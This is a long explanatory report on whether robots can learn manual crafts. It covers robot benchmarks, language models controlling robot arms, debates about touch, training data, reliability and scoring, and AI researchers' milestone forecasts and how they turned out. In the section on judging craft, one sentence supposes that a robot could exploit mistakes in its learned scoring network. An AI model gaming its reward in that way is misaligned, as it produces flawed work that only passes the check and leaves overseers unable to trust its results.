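RoboDojo, a benchmark by academics from several universities, has 42 simulated tasks, including fitting tubes into a rack and arranging numbered tiles to make the largest possible number. In late 2026, 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Manifold AI had set a new top score, an average success rate of just 36.05%. The leading American companies are mostly absent from such leaderboards. Almost nobody outside Figure, Generalist or Skild has tested their latest models, so the best robots may be better than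 the public rankings suggest, or less reliable than they look in videos.

### Language models at the controls

Some general language models can now control a robot arm without special training, though they were bad at this until recently. In *Claude plays robotics* (July 2026), Berman, Ilie and colleagues gave several models control of real and simulated robots. On a standard set of robot-arm tasks, the best of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, succeeded 5.5% of the time, compared with 86% for a specialised robot model.

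OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later. When the independent evaluator Robocurve asked models to put a block in a bowl, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded 5% of the time and Astra 95%. Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave Astra a cheap robot arm, some paintbrushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge to copy. The Economist reported that Astra could teach itself to paint the bridge, and Understanding Robots called the result after five iterations "astonishingly good".

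This demonstration was striking because nobody had programmed the brushstrokes. But Astra was copying a picture, and no jury compared its painting with an artist's.

Nvidia tested Astra more systematically in RoboLab-120, a set of simulated handling tasks. unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Success | Time per decision | Cost per successful task |
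|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, in a continuous coding session | 74.8% | – | about $36.40 |
| Astra, giving commands directly | 66.3% | about 18.6 seconds | about $1.96 |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, a robot model | 36.8% | milliseconds | – |
| π0.5, a robot model | 28.0% | milliseconds | – |

The best specialised model on the public leaderboard scored 51.0%, though Nvidia had not run that model itself. Astra therefore succeeded more often than models built for robots, but with 18 seconds between decisions it could not catch a falling cup. On RoboDojo, Astra did well at tasks that require knowledge, such as the numbered tiles, and struggled with precise handling. It briefly ranked first because enough of the 42 tasks required knowledge.

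Better control software can remove some of the delay. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a Robocurve experiment in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright with real robot arms, a job a person could do in a few seconds. With the original software, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. When it could send several commands at once and adjust their speed, it succeeded in all ten, took four minutes and cost $12.72 per attempt instead of $164.34.

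Robots still have trouble using their fingers. In November 2026 the company Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts and played a toy piano perfectly. But none of the models got any laundry into a washing machine, and together they put only five dishes in a dishwasher in 90 attempts. Whenever the robot put a box on a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers.

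Researchers disagree about whether general models will replace specialised ones. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2026 and moved the researchers into its main research and applied groups because it had found that general models could control robots directly. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, thinks one large model could handle both the reasoning and the movements. Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University expects robots to need small models that run on board without a constant internet connection. A large model could also decide what to do while a small one moves the hands. Figure already uses OpenAI's models to help its robots keep track of multi-step jobs.

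### Keys, cables and furniture

Learning robots have come closest to a craft in precise work with tools and close-fitting parts. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence trained its model for a "Robot Olympics" of difficult everyday tasks, such as turning a key in a lock and washing a greasy pan. Most tasks required less than nine hours of new data. Rivière and Denain put the average success rate at about 52%, and estimate that the robot took about five times as long as a person to use the key. The robot peeled an orange, but only with a tool, which broke the rules.

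Other robots have done single jobs more reliably. A ByteDance system threaded shoelaces through eyelets 83% of the time, at about a fifth of human speed. Another robot inserted four kinds of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds for each. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug flexible cables into battery packs. If that claim is right, a robot can match factory workers at a fiddly job it repeats all day. None of these demonstrations showed the skill carrying over to a new lock, shoe or connector.

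Robots had made surprisingly little progress in assembling furniture by February 2026. Rivière and Denain asked whether a robot could assemble an unfamiliar IKEA dressing table in at most four times as long as an average person takes. The closest attempt they found was at the University of California, Berkeley, where a robot positioned the planks of a simple shelf while a person did all the screwing. The robot could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank needed special handles. In some ways this was less than the chair-building robot had done in 2018, although programmers had written out every step for that robot, whereas the Berkeley robot had learned its task.

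These tests compared robots with average workers, ordinary adults and remote operators, but not with master craftsmen. No test involved cutting two pieces of wood to fit together, which carpentry apprentices learn early on. The best general models can now attempt, slowly and with frequent failures, many of the jobs a ten-year-old does around the house, but they have not yet shown a beginner's skill in carpentry.

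## The dispute over touch, training data and reliability

Some roboticists expect more training data to do for robots what it did for language models. Others think handwork has obstacles that games and language did not have. Their doubts concern touch, the supply of data, reliability on long jobs and the difficulty of judging the results. MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* describes a formal debate on the question at the International Conference on Robotics and Automation in May 2025.

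### Touch

Companies such as Figure and Tesla train humanoid robots largely on video of people using their hands. Rodney Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks this won't produce dexterity. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he points out that the hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other sensors, in the muscles and tendons, measure stretch and force.

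Brooks describes two films from a Swedish laboratory. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she takes four times as long. She could still see the match and feel the forces in her muscles, so the loss of fingertip touch alone seems to have slowed her. The first film would show a robot learning from it where her fingers went but not how hard they pressed.

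He also argues that earlier successes in machine learning relied on good ways of recording the world. Speech recognition starts from sound that engineers process with methods developed for telephones, and language models start from writing. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back.

Robot hands have some of the necessary parts. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, some can move in 27 independent ways, compared with about two dozen for a human hand. Some companies have fitted thousands of touch sensors into one fingertip, more than a human fingertip has, but none of these sensors can withstand heavy use. Combining the parts is also difficult. ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, describes a project to put one company's touch-sensitive skin on another's robot hand. The project required work on the mechanics, electronics, calibration and software.

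Surgery suggests that sight can replace much of the sense of touch. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, observes in Infinite Tech's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025) that for many years surgeons operating through robots could not feel what they touched. They still sewed wounds and removed appendixes with simple grippers by watching how the tissue deformed. In the STAR tests, surgeons did better with the da Vinci robot than with ordinary instruments.

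But those surgeons had spent their lives touching things, so they could tell from a dent in the tissue roughly how hard they were pressing. Surgery therefore shows only that a skilled person can work without touch, not that someone can learn a skill without it.

Experiments with robots support Brooks on the value of touch. *On the Importance of Tactile Sensing for Imitation Learning* (2025) describes a robot that learned to light matches from a few human demonstrations. Touch sensing reliably improved its success with every amount of data the researchers used, and also helped it wipe a whiteboard. The results suggest that current sensors are good enough to be useful.

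Researchers are also starting to record touch. *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) presents a robot model trained partly on data from an arm with touch sensors. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, whose approach MIT CSAIL calls "force-centric". The wearer's glove holds a robot hand about 10 cm from their own. The robot hand follows their fingers and records what it touches. Brooks's argument is therefore much stronger against training on video alone than against robot learning in general.

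Grippers without humanlike fingers have also done more than one might expect. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) shows a robot spreading peanut butter with a knife, turning a sock inside out and using a key. Brooks quotes a colleague's guess, based on videos, that robots trained by demonstration were accurate to about 1–3 cm. Putting a key in a lock requires much greater accuracy, though a fine wooden joint requires even more.

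A carver feels the wood mostly through the tool. The robot that built a chair frame had no artificial skin and used force sensors to find the holes. A similar sensor behind a chisel could measure the wood's resistance. Artificial skin may matter more for picking up a thin strip of inlay.

To settle the argument for a given craft, researchers could train identical robots with and without touch data and keep increasing the amount of training data for each. If the robot without touch caught up, Brooks would be wrong about that craft. *Hand dexterity remains a barrier to automation*, which Ryu, Ahn and Cho wrote on behalf of the robotics company RLWRLD, describes a proposed dexterity test called DexBench that may provide suitable tasks. One of the test's five categories requires robots to detect slips by force or fit parts that the camera can't see.

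### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, compares the training data of language models and robots by converting both into time. For text, he asks how long a person would take to read it all:

years = T / (k × w × m)

*Five Orders of Magnitude on Purpose* (2026) puts the training text of a leading model at roughly 15 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. At the 1.3 tokens per word that Sawtell-Rickson (2026) assumes in *The Scale of Robot Training*, that is about 11.5 trillion words. Reading them at Goldberg's speed of 238 words a minute would take about 48 billion minutes, or 92,000 years without sleep, which is close to Goldberg's figure of 100,000.

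The estimated reading time depends heavily on the assumed amount of text. Sawtell-Rickson gets 20,000 years with a faster reader and what must be a much smaller collection. In Automated's *Solving Robotics' Hardest Problems* (2025), Goldberg converts 1.2 billion hours to 120,000 years by counting 10,000 hours as a year. A year has 8,766 hours, so the figure should be about 137,000.

Goldberg put the largest robot dataset at about one year of data. He wrote that at that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years. He later told Infinite Tech that he was "sort of exaggerating to make a point". He expects people to close the gap eventually but doubts it will happen soon.

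Companies already collect data much faster. IBM's *The data gap that’s holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI, a data supplier, gathered over 100,000 hours in less than a year. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* gives the size of the largest open dataset, and *ZERITH V2.5* (2026) adds an example of one developer's own recordings:

| Robot data | Hours | Years of continuous recording | Source |
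|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K, the largest open dataset | about 3,500 | 0.4 | Understanding AI |
| One developer's recordings, after selection | 6,000 | 0.7 | *ZERITH V2.5* |
| Physical Intelligence's early collection | 10,000 | 1.1 | Automated |
| Scale AI's collection in under a year | over 100,000 | over 11 | IBM |
| Package sorting by Ambi Robotics over four years | about 190,000 | 22 | Goldberg |
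| Goldberg's target | about 877 million | 100,000 | Goldberg |

At 100,000 hours a year, reaching the target would still take nearly 9,000 years, though nobody knows whether a robot needs that much data. Goldberg thinks it may need more than a language model does, because movement is more complex than text. But a 30-year-old joiner has been awake for only about 175,000 hours, less than Ambi's machines have recorded. Evolution gave the joiner a head start, but the comparison shows that the amount of data a learner needs depends on how well it uses it.

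### Collecting data faster

AgiBot's "data factory" in Shanghai records remotely controlled robots in 3,000 square metres of purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. Goldberg says in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren't advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025) that eight hours of operating a robot this way produces only eight hours of data. A company can collect more by running many robots at once.

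Closing Goldberg's gap would take 10,000 robots ten years if they worked without a break, or thirty years at eight hours a day. A Chinese humanoid costs about $50,000, according to the Economist article in the Hindustan Times, so the fleet would cost around $500 million. If each robot needed an operator the whole time, wages at an assumed $10 an hour would add nearly $9 billion.

The article also reports an unnamed robotics executive's estimate that 10,000 robots could gather data much faster than YouTube adds content. Such a fleet would record at most 167 hours a minute, about a third of the often-quoted 500 hours of new video uploaded to YouTube each minute. Goldberg's estimate that YouTube holds 35,000 years of video is probably far too low, because at 500 hours a minute people would upload that much in about 14 months. If his estimate were right, YouTube would have added an average of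 only 1,750 years of video a year over about twenty years, compared with 10,000 for the robots, and the executive's claim would be more plausible. Even if the robots recorded fewer hours than YouTube adds, each hour would be more useful because it would include the motor commands.

Other kinds of data could reduce the number of robots needed. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* sets a smaller target of 2 trillion useful tokens, which it estimates one robot would need 70,000 years to collect. The essay then assumes 1,000 robots, with ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every year of robot data. It divides by 1,000, by 10 and by 10 again to get 0.7 years. However, one year of robot data plus ten of each other kind makes 21 years of data, not 100. Dividing by 21 gives about 3.3 years, which is still a short time for a project the essay prices at a billion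 dollars.

That estimate treats an hour of simulation or video as equal to an hour with a real robot, which is doubtful for handwork. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 settings. According to Understanding AI, a model trained on this data could get a real robot to put an apple on a plate. The researchers didn't try fitting parts together or handling cloth and rope, which are harder to simulate.

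World models, networks that generate video of what would happen if a robot moved in a certain way, may help because nobody has to program the physics. But they struggle with situations unlike their training data, so a world model would need recordings of wood splitting to predict it well.

Recording people at work provides training data without the cost of a robot. The startup Asimov pays workers to wear sensors, and sometimes offers to cover their whole salary if the job is interesting enough. It also cleans customers' homes, free the first time and from $10 an hour after that, presumably because a second recording of the same home is worth less. *WALL-SS* (2026) used recordings of people holding a robot-style gripper, which makes their movements easier to transfer to a robot. *AtomEgo* (2026) combined about 1,080 hours of mostly first-person recordings with robot data. It had people and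 robots do the same tasks so the model could learn how their movements correspond.

Goldberg objects that ordinary video doesn't show finger movements precisely in three dimensions. The objection is weaker if the workers being recorded wear sensors. Recording a hundred violin makers for a working year would produce about 200,000 hours of data, twice Scale AI's collection. If a robot already had general manual skills, the extra data needed for one craft might therefore be fairly cheap to collect.

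The cheapest data would come from robots that customers pay to use. Ambi's machines collected their 22 years' worth of data while sorting over 100 million packages. *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* reports that Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, expects a "self-improvement flywheel", in which working robots supply data that makes them better, so customers buy more of them. But a robot has to be useful before anyone will buy it, and a robot learns little about carving from sorting packages.

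Developers could test the data argument by measuring how often robots fail at unfamiliar jobs as they add training data. If each doubling of the data cut the failure rate by a similar proportion, they could estimate how much data a given craft would need. If the failure rate stopped falling while robots still couldn't fit a joint, the obstacle would be something other than the amount of that kind of data.

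### One slip in five hundred steps

A piece of furniture may take 500 steps, ten times as many as the chair with fifty cuts. If a robot again gets each one right 99% of the time, with independent errors and no repairs, its chance of making a flawless piece is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The robot would spoil about 150 pieces for every good one. To make a flawless piece 90% of the time, it could fail on only about one step in 4,750. (If errors cluster, for example because one blunt chisel spoils many cuts in the same piece, more pieces come out flawless at the same average error rate.)

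Repair changes this dramatically. If e is the error rate per step, r is the share of errors that the robot notices and successfully repairs, and n is the number of steps, the chance of a good piece is

P = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

With e = 1% and n = 500, the results are:

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of a good piece |
|---|---|
| none | 0.7% |
| 50% | 8% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 95% |

A robot that repairs 90% of its errors does as well as one that makes a tenth as many and repairs none. Developers can train robots to repair errors. *WALL-SS*, for example, learned partly from recordings of people intervening and of robots recovering from mistakes.

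The calculation is too generous for crafts in which some errors are permanent. A robot can pick up a dropped part, tighten a loose clamp or shorten a leg that is too long, but it can't thicken a violin plate that it has carved too thin. If a carved nose splits off along the grain, even the best repair will be visible. In surgery, some cuts cause permanent injury.

Suppose 50 of the 500 steps are irreversible cuts, and the robot repairs 99% of its errors on the other 450. The chance of a good piece is then 0.99^50 × 0.9999^450, or about 58%. Nearly all the risk comes from the 50 cuts. If the robot makes those cuts correctly 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, the chance rises to 91%.

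Craftsmen reduce this risk by approaching the final size gradually. A violin maker removes thin shavings and measures the plate between cuts, so one bad stroke rarely takes off too much. Robots could do the same, perhaps with more frequent checks, but measuring doesn't help when the wood splits without warning.

The acceptable failure rate depends on the job. Goldberg told Automated that a warehouse can tolerate several percent of failed grasps, whereas dropping a single silicon wafer can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A maker of cheap pine stools could throw away four in ten if it had a reliable way to identify the bad ones, but someone carving a rare piece of old timber couldn't accept that failure rate.

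A test to settle whether robots are reliable enough would have to follow a robot through a hundred complete pieces and count every human intervention and every spoiled piece. In the PhAIL tests, the best model needed help every four minutes. At that rate, a robot would need help 600 times on a piece that took 40 hours.

### The cost of judging craft

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in training. If three violin makers each spent ten minutes judging each of that many violins, they would need about 1,200 working years in total. A single verdict on a finished violin also doesn't show which of its thousands of cuts were bad. Some faults, such as a joint that opens as the wood dries, may not appear for years.

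Rewarding a robot only for success can give it too little to learn from. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot had to hammer a nail. The robot started with random movements, which almost never drive a nail, so it learned nothing when rewarded only for success. The researchers then rewarded intermediate steps, and the robot learned in 50 hours, but with an awkward technique. With 25 human demonstrations, it took about six hours and hammered better. Copying people first makes practice much more efficient, but the robot still needs a score to practice against if it is to surpass them.

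Machines could score many parts of a craft automatically, so a shortage of human judges would not limit training on those parts. A camera can measure the gaps in a joint, and a gauge can measure the thickness of a violin plate. If a robot took ten minutes to cut and measure a simple joint, a hundred robots working continuously could make over five million in a year, more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played. The robots would use a great deal of wood, and they would need a system to load it and sharpen the tools, but these are engineering problems.

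But such scores can mislead. A robot rewarded only for closing gaps might force joints together so tightly that they split later. Developers could instead train a network to predict experts' choices, as they do for language models, and use it to score the robot's practice. The robot might then learn to exploit the network's mistakes, so experts would have to keep checking the robot's work.

A fairly cheap experiment could show how serious the scoring problem is for each craft. Instruments would measure a few hundred joints or violin plates, and makers would rank the same pieces blind. If the measurements predicted the rankings, robots could practise mostly unattended. If the makers agreed with one another but the measurements didn't predict their rankings, developers would need to pay for many expert judgements. If the makers disagreed with one another, robots would have no single standard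 to practise towards.

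## Expert forecasts from 2016 to 2026 and how they turned out

Researchers haven't yet run most of the experiments that could settle the dispute over handwork, so forecasts about it depend heavily on expert judgement. Since 2016, AI Impacts has been asking AI researchers when machines will be able to write a bestseller, fold laundry and do several dozen other tasks. Some of the predicted dates have now passed.

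### Who answered the surveys

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published at leading venues for AI research. In 2016 and 2022 these were two machine learning conferences, and since 2023 they have been five conferences and a journal. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes the first survey, and Grace and colleagues describe the next two. A fourth took place in December 2024, but its results didn't appear until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, gives the main ones:

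| Survey | People invited | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | – | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The last two columns give the year by which respondents, taken together, saw an even chance that machines could do everything better and more cheaply than people. The date for all tasks hardly moved in six years, then came 18 years closer between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. ChatGPT appeared a few months after the 2022 survey closed. (The researchers analysed only 1,580 of the 2024 responses, after removing people they had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* still calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the one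 before it was larger.)

The milestone forecasts, which concern single tasks, are more useful for judging creative work and physical craft. The 2016 survey had 32 milestones. The 2023 survey kept them all, including some that machines had arguably already reached, and added seven. Each respondent saw only a few, so each question got 24 to 52 answers in 2016 and about 250 in 2023. In the later surveys, respondents estimated when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose to, build a system to do it in less than a year.

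### How the median year is calculated

Half of the respondents named the years in which the chance of success would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of success by three fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

The researchers fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. The curve F_i(t) is person i's probability that the task will be feasible within t years. They then averaged the curves of all N people:

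F(t) = (F_1(t) + F_2(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The median year is the one in which this average reaches 50%. Suppose three people think a task has an even chance after 5, 10 and 100 years, and their curves have the simplest gamma shape:

| Years from now | First person | Second person | Third person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 29% | 3% | 28% |
| 10 | 75% | 50% | 7% | 44% |
| 13 | 84% | 59% | 9% | 51% |

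The group's median is a little under 13 years, although the middle person said 10 and the average of the three dates is 38. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement calls.

These choices can change whether a forecast looks right. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 2016 forecasts with events up to about 2023, but several of its dates differ from the original paper's. It gives 2023 for a good school essay, 2026 for assembling LEGO and 2046 for a bestseller, while the paper's figures work out to 2026, 2024 and 2049. Many of Asterisk's dates are exactly 5, 10 or 30 years after the survey. People like round numbers, so these dates are probably the middle respondent's own answers. Asterisk judges that AI first wrote a good school essay in 2023, which makes the researchers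 exactly right by its dates but about three years too cautious by the paper's.

### Ten milestones

The 2016 forecasts in the next table are from the original paper. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, experts gave all but six of the 39 tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, which the table shows as "by 2033". VentureBeat reports a 2023 forecast of 17 years for house wiring.

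| Milestone, with its main conditions | 2016 forecast | 2023 forecast | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 2034 | by 2033 | not shown |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time, using only video of the screen | 2022 | by 2033 | not shown |
| Translate most kinds of text in most popular languages about as well as a fluent but untrained person | 2024 | by 2033 | probably met by 2024 |
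| Write a school history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | by 2033 | met, about 2023 |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40, as a complete audio file | 2027 | by 2033 | not shown; an AI-generated song reached number 58 |
| Write a novel or short story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list | 2049 | by 2033 | not shown |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing shop employee | 2022 | by 2033 | not met |
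| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions, with general-purpose robot hardware | 2024 | by 2033 | not shown |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house, given a one-sentence description of the task | not asked | 2040 | not met |
| Do a surgeon's whole job better and more cheaply than a human | 2053 | after 2053 | not met |

The Go question has its condition because AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol two months before the survey opened. Lee had played an estimated 50,000 games in his life, according to the question. AlphaGo Zero needed roughly 2.5 million games, about fifty times as many, to overtake the version that beat him.

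The researchers' StarCraft forecast was too early by its exact wording but close on the general level of play. AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019, three years before the forecast date, but it didn't have to work from video of the screen and hadn't shown that it could win half its games against the very best players. Their poker forecast was more accurate. They expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker by about 2020, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019.

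The forecast for folding laundry is the most clearly wrong. The researchers' median forecast was less than six years, and more than ten have passed. Physical Intelligence's robots fold T-shirts fairly reliably but far more slowly than people, so they don't meet the speed condition. A lack of effort doesn't explain this well, because several companies have put a lot of money and work into the task. It is a better explanation for the LEGO task, which has less commercial value.

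### Creative and manual forecasts

The errors in the two groups have tended to go in opposite directions. AI met the essay milestone early or on time, and probably met the translation milestone close to its forecast date. Both manual milestones whose dates have passed, laundry and LEGO, are late. The sample is small, and creative forecasts could still turn out too early. The Top 40 song is forecast for 2027, and nobody has yet shown that an AI novel is good enough for the bestseller list.

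Revisions to the forecasts show the same split. In a separate 2019 survey by another team, the forecast date for a bestselling novel was 2034, fifteen years earlier than in the 2016 survey (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, *Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Between 2022 and 2023, the average forecast for the novel moved six years earlier. That average excludes extreme answers and people who were asked for probabilities instead of years. On the same basis, the forecast for laundry moved 0.7 years earlier and the one for LEGO 0.4 years later, and neither change was distinguishable from zero. A year of striking progress in chatbots evidently made researchers more optimistic about fiction but barely changed their view of household robots.

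Forecasts for some physical skills also fell, by about six years for surgery and three and a half for a two-legged robot beating the fastest humans over 5 km of city streets. In 2016 the researchers expected a robot to win that race in about 2028. The robot that broke the 100-metre record in August 2026 ran on a track, which is a much easier test.

The researchers also misjudged how hard writing was compared with mathematics. In 2016 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel in 33 years and to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, in 34. A Google DeepMind system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The contests differ, but the Putnam forecast now looks decades too late. By 2023 the researchers expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could regularly produce publishable new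 theorems.

The forecast for songs changed less. In 2016 the researchers expected that in about 2027 AI would produce a song that experienced listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the forecast was 2028 or earlier. The published listening tests have used songs by independent artists, so they don't show whether AI has met this standard.

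### A score for the 2016 forecasts

Levermore (2023) checked the 2016 milestones in March 2023, and judged that the researchers had expected nine by then and that ten had happened. He also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average of

(p − o)²

over all the milestones, where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

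The researchers scored 0.21, which Levermore calls a fairly good job. Their score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to happen 1.5 times sooner (0.29). So up to 2023 their forecasts did not generally lean towards optimism or pessimism, though individual forecasts were wrong in both directions.

But 0.21 is only slightly better than the score for always saying 50%. If Levermore scored all 32 milestones, a person who knew that ten would happen, but not which ones, could have given each a 31% chance and also scored 0.21. The researchers were good at guessing how many advances would happen but much less good at guessing which tasks AI would manage first, which is what a forecast about one craft requires.

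The score also depends on how a few borderline milestones are judged. Levermore first calculated 0.19, then changed his mind about two of them, including StarCraft.

### Same people, different dates

Small changes in a question can move the answers by more than a decade. In 2023, respondents asked how many years it would take for machines to do all tasks gave a median of 17, while those asked for probabilities at fixed dates gave a median of 34. The published forecast of 24 years combines the two groups and may not match what either group would say after more thought.

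AI Impacts also used a less direct method, asking people how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human level the field had covered in that time. An answer of 25% in five years, for example, implies 20 years for the whole distance at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years forecast for all tasks. Yet the forecast for all occupations was 93 years, even though occupations are made up of tasks.

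The group's 2023 forecast for surgery contradicts its forecast for all human tasks. Its median date for machines to do every human task was 2047, but its date for replacing surgeons was later than 2053, even though surgery is a human task. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so their views shouldn't differ this much on average. People probably think of software when asked about tasks in general, and of an operating theatre when asked about a surgeon. If so, dates for "all tasks" are a poor guide to handwork, and a question that names a particular craft is a better guide to it.

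Many respondents also hadn't given the subject much thought. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had thought "a great deal" about when machines would reach human level. The researchers had to discard answers from about 200 people who gave lower probabilities for later dates, which is inconsistent because a task that is feasible in ten years is still feasible in twenty.

### Who is missing

The response rate has fallen with each survey, to 10% in 2024. This could skew the results if the people who didn't reply had different views, but Grace and colleagues found no sign of a large bias in 2023. They offered participants $50 and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong opinions wouldn't be more likely to reply.

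Some groups were still under-represented. In 2023, industry workers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. Portfolio reports that the leading AI companies were probably under-represented in 2024 too, because they now publish less at these venues. Their staff know the newest systems best but also have a commercial interest in optimism.

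The surveys weren't aimed at roboticists either. This may not matter much for the general forecasts, because when Toby Walsh put almost the same question about all tasks to both groups in 2017, the median answer was 2065 from roboticists and 2061 from other AI experts. It is harder to say whether roboticists would also have given similar dates for laundry. They would at least have known more about how badly robots handled cloth.

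The researchers' forecasts differed widely by region. In 2016, those who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do all tasks within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those from North America. The two groups were much closer on when machines would do surgeons' work, expecting it within 31 and 41 years respectively.

### When does a milestone count as met?

A milestone defined by feasibility can be met without anyone seeing it, since a laboratory might be able to build a LEGO robot within a year but never do so. Levermore counted only milestones that someone had met publicly, which could make the forecasts look more premature than they were.

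The phrase "good enough" also makes the song and novel questions hard to settle. Most good songs never reach the Top 40, so an AI song could be good enough and still miss it. Another could chart because listeners were curious about AI. A question about actual chart position would be clearer, but the answer would depend on marketing as well as music.

Forecasters can avoid some of these arguments by fixing the test in advance, but a near miss then counts as false. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who scored his own predictions, gave a 60% chance that programs using deep learning (neural networks with many layers) would make progress at StarCraft. He had defined progress as a top-three place in an annual tournament. The best such program came fourth, so he marked the forecast false, while admitting that it was true on a looser reading. He also gave a 50% chance that AI would beat a professional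 StarCraft player by the end of 2018. AlphaStar did so that December.

### Panels and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts and compares it with superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, and with the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that began in April 2026. One question concerned the time horizon at 80% reliability, as measured on software tasks by the research group METR. It was then about 1.5 hours:

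| Group | Median forecast for the end of 2026 | Median year for reaching 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' two answers don't fit together well. If the horizon grows from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months, it doubles every seven months. At that pace it would reach 8 hours in autumn 2027, so the median expert must expect a sharp slowdown or hasn't compared the two answers. The superforecasters were closer to their own short-term trend. These forecasts are about programming, but experts could make the same mistake with robots, predicting steady progress over the next year and then a distant date that doesn't fit that pace.

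Experts on the same panel also disagree widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites a 2025 question about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave a chance of around 81% or more, and another quarter gave 30% or less. A median would hide this disagreement. Surveys of AI researchers may also attract people who are optimistic about their field, according to the review.

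Readers can also misinterpret a panel's numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected a report in which 23% appeared to be the probability of very rapid AI progress by 2030. The figure was actually the average expert's estimate of the share of panellists who would choose "rapid" as the best description of events. An expert could be certain that progress would be slower and still expect 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

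### Forecasts for manual jobs

House wiring is the task in these surveys closest to a skilled trade. An electrician has to work in cramped spaces, drill through whatever is behind the plaster and leave the wiring safe. Under the terms of the question, the AI gets a one-sentence description of the task and the information about the house that an electrician would get, but no further human help. The 2040 date is for competent work, not for matching the best electricians.

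The researchers also forecast dates for three jobs that are at least partly manual. In 2016 they expected machines to be better and cheaper than truck drivers by 2027, shop assistants by 2031 and surgeons by 2053. All three dates were later in the 2022 and 2023 surveys, even though the date for all tasks had moved earlier.

They still didn't regard manual trades as the last to go. In 2023 AI Impacts asked them to name an occupation that would be among the final ones to become fully automatable, and sorted the replies into standard categories:

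| Category | Replies |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

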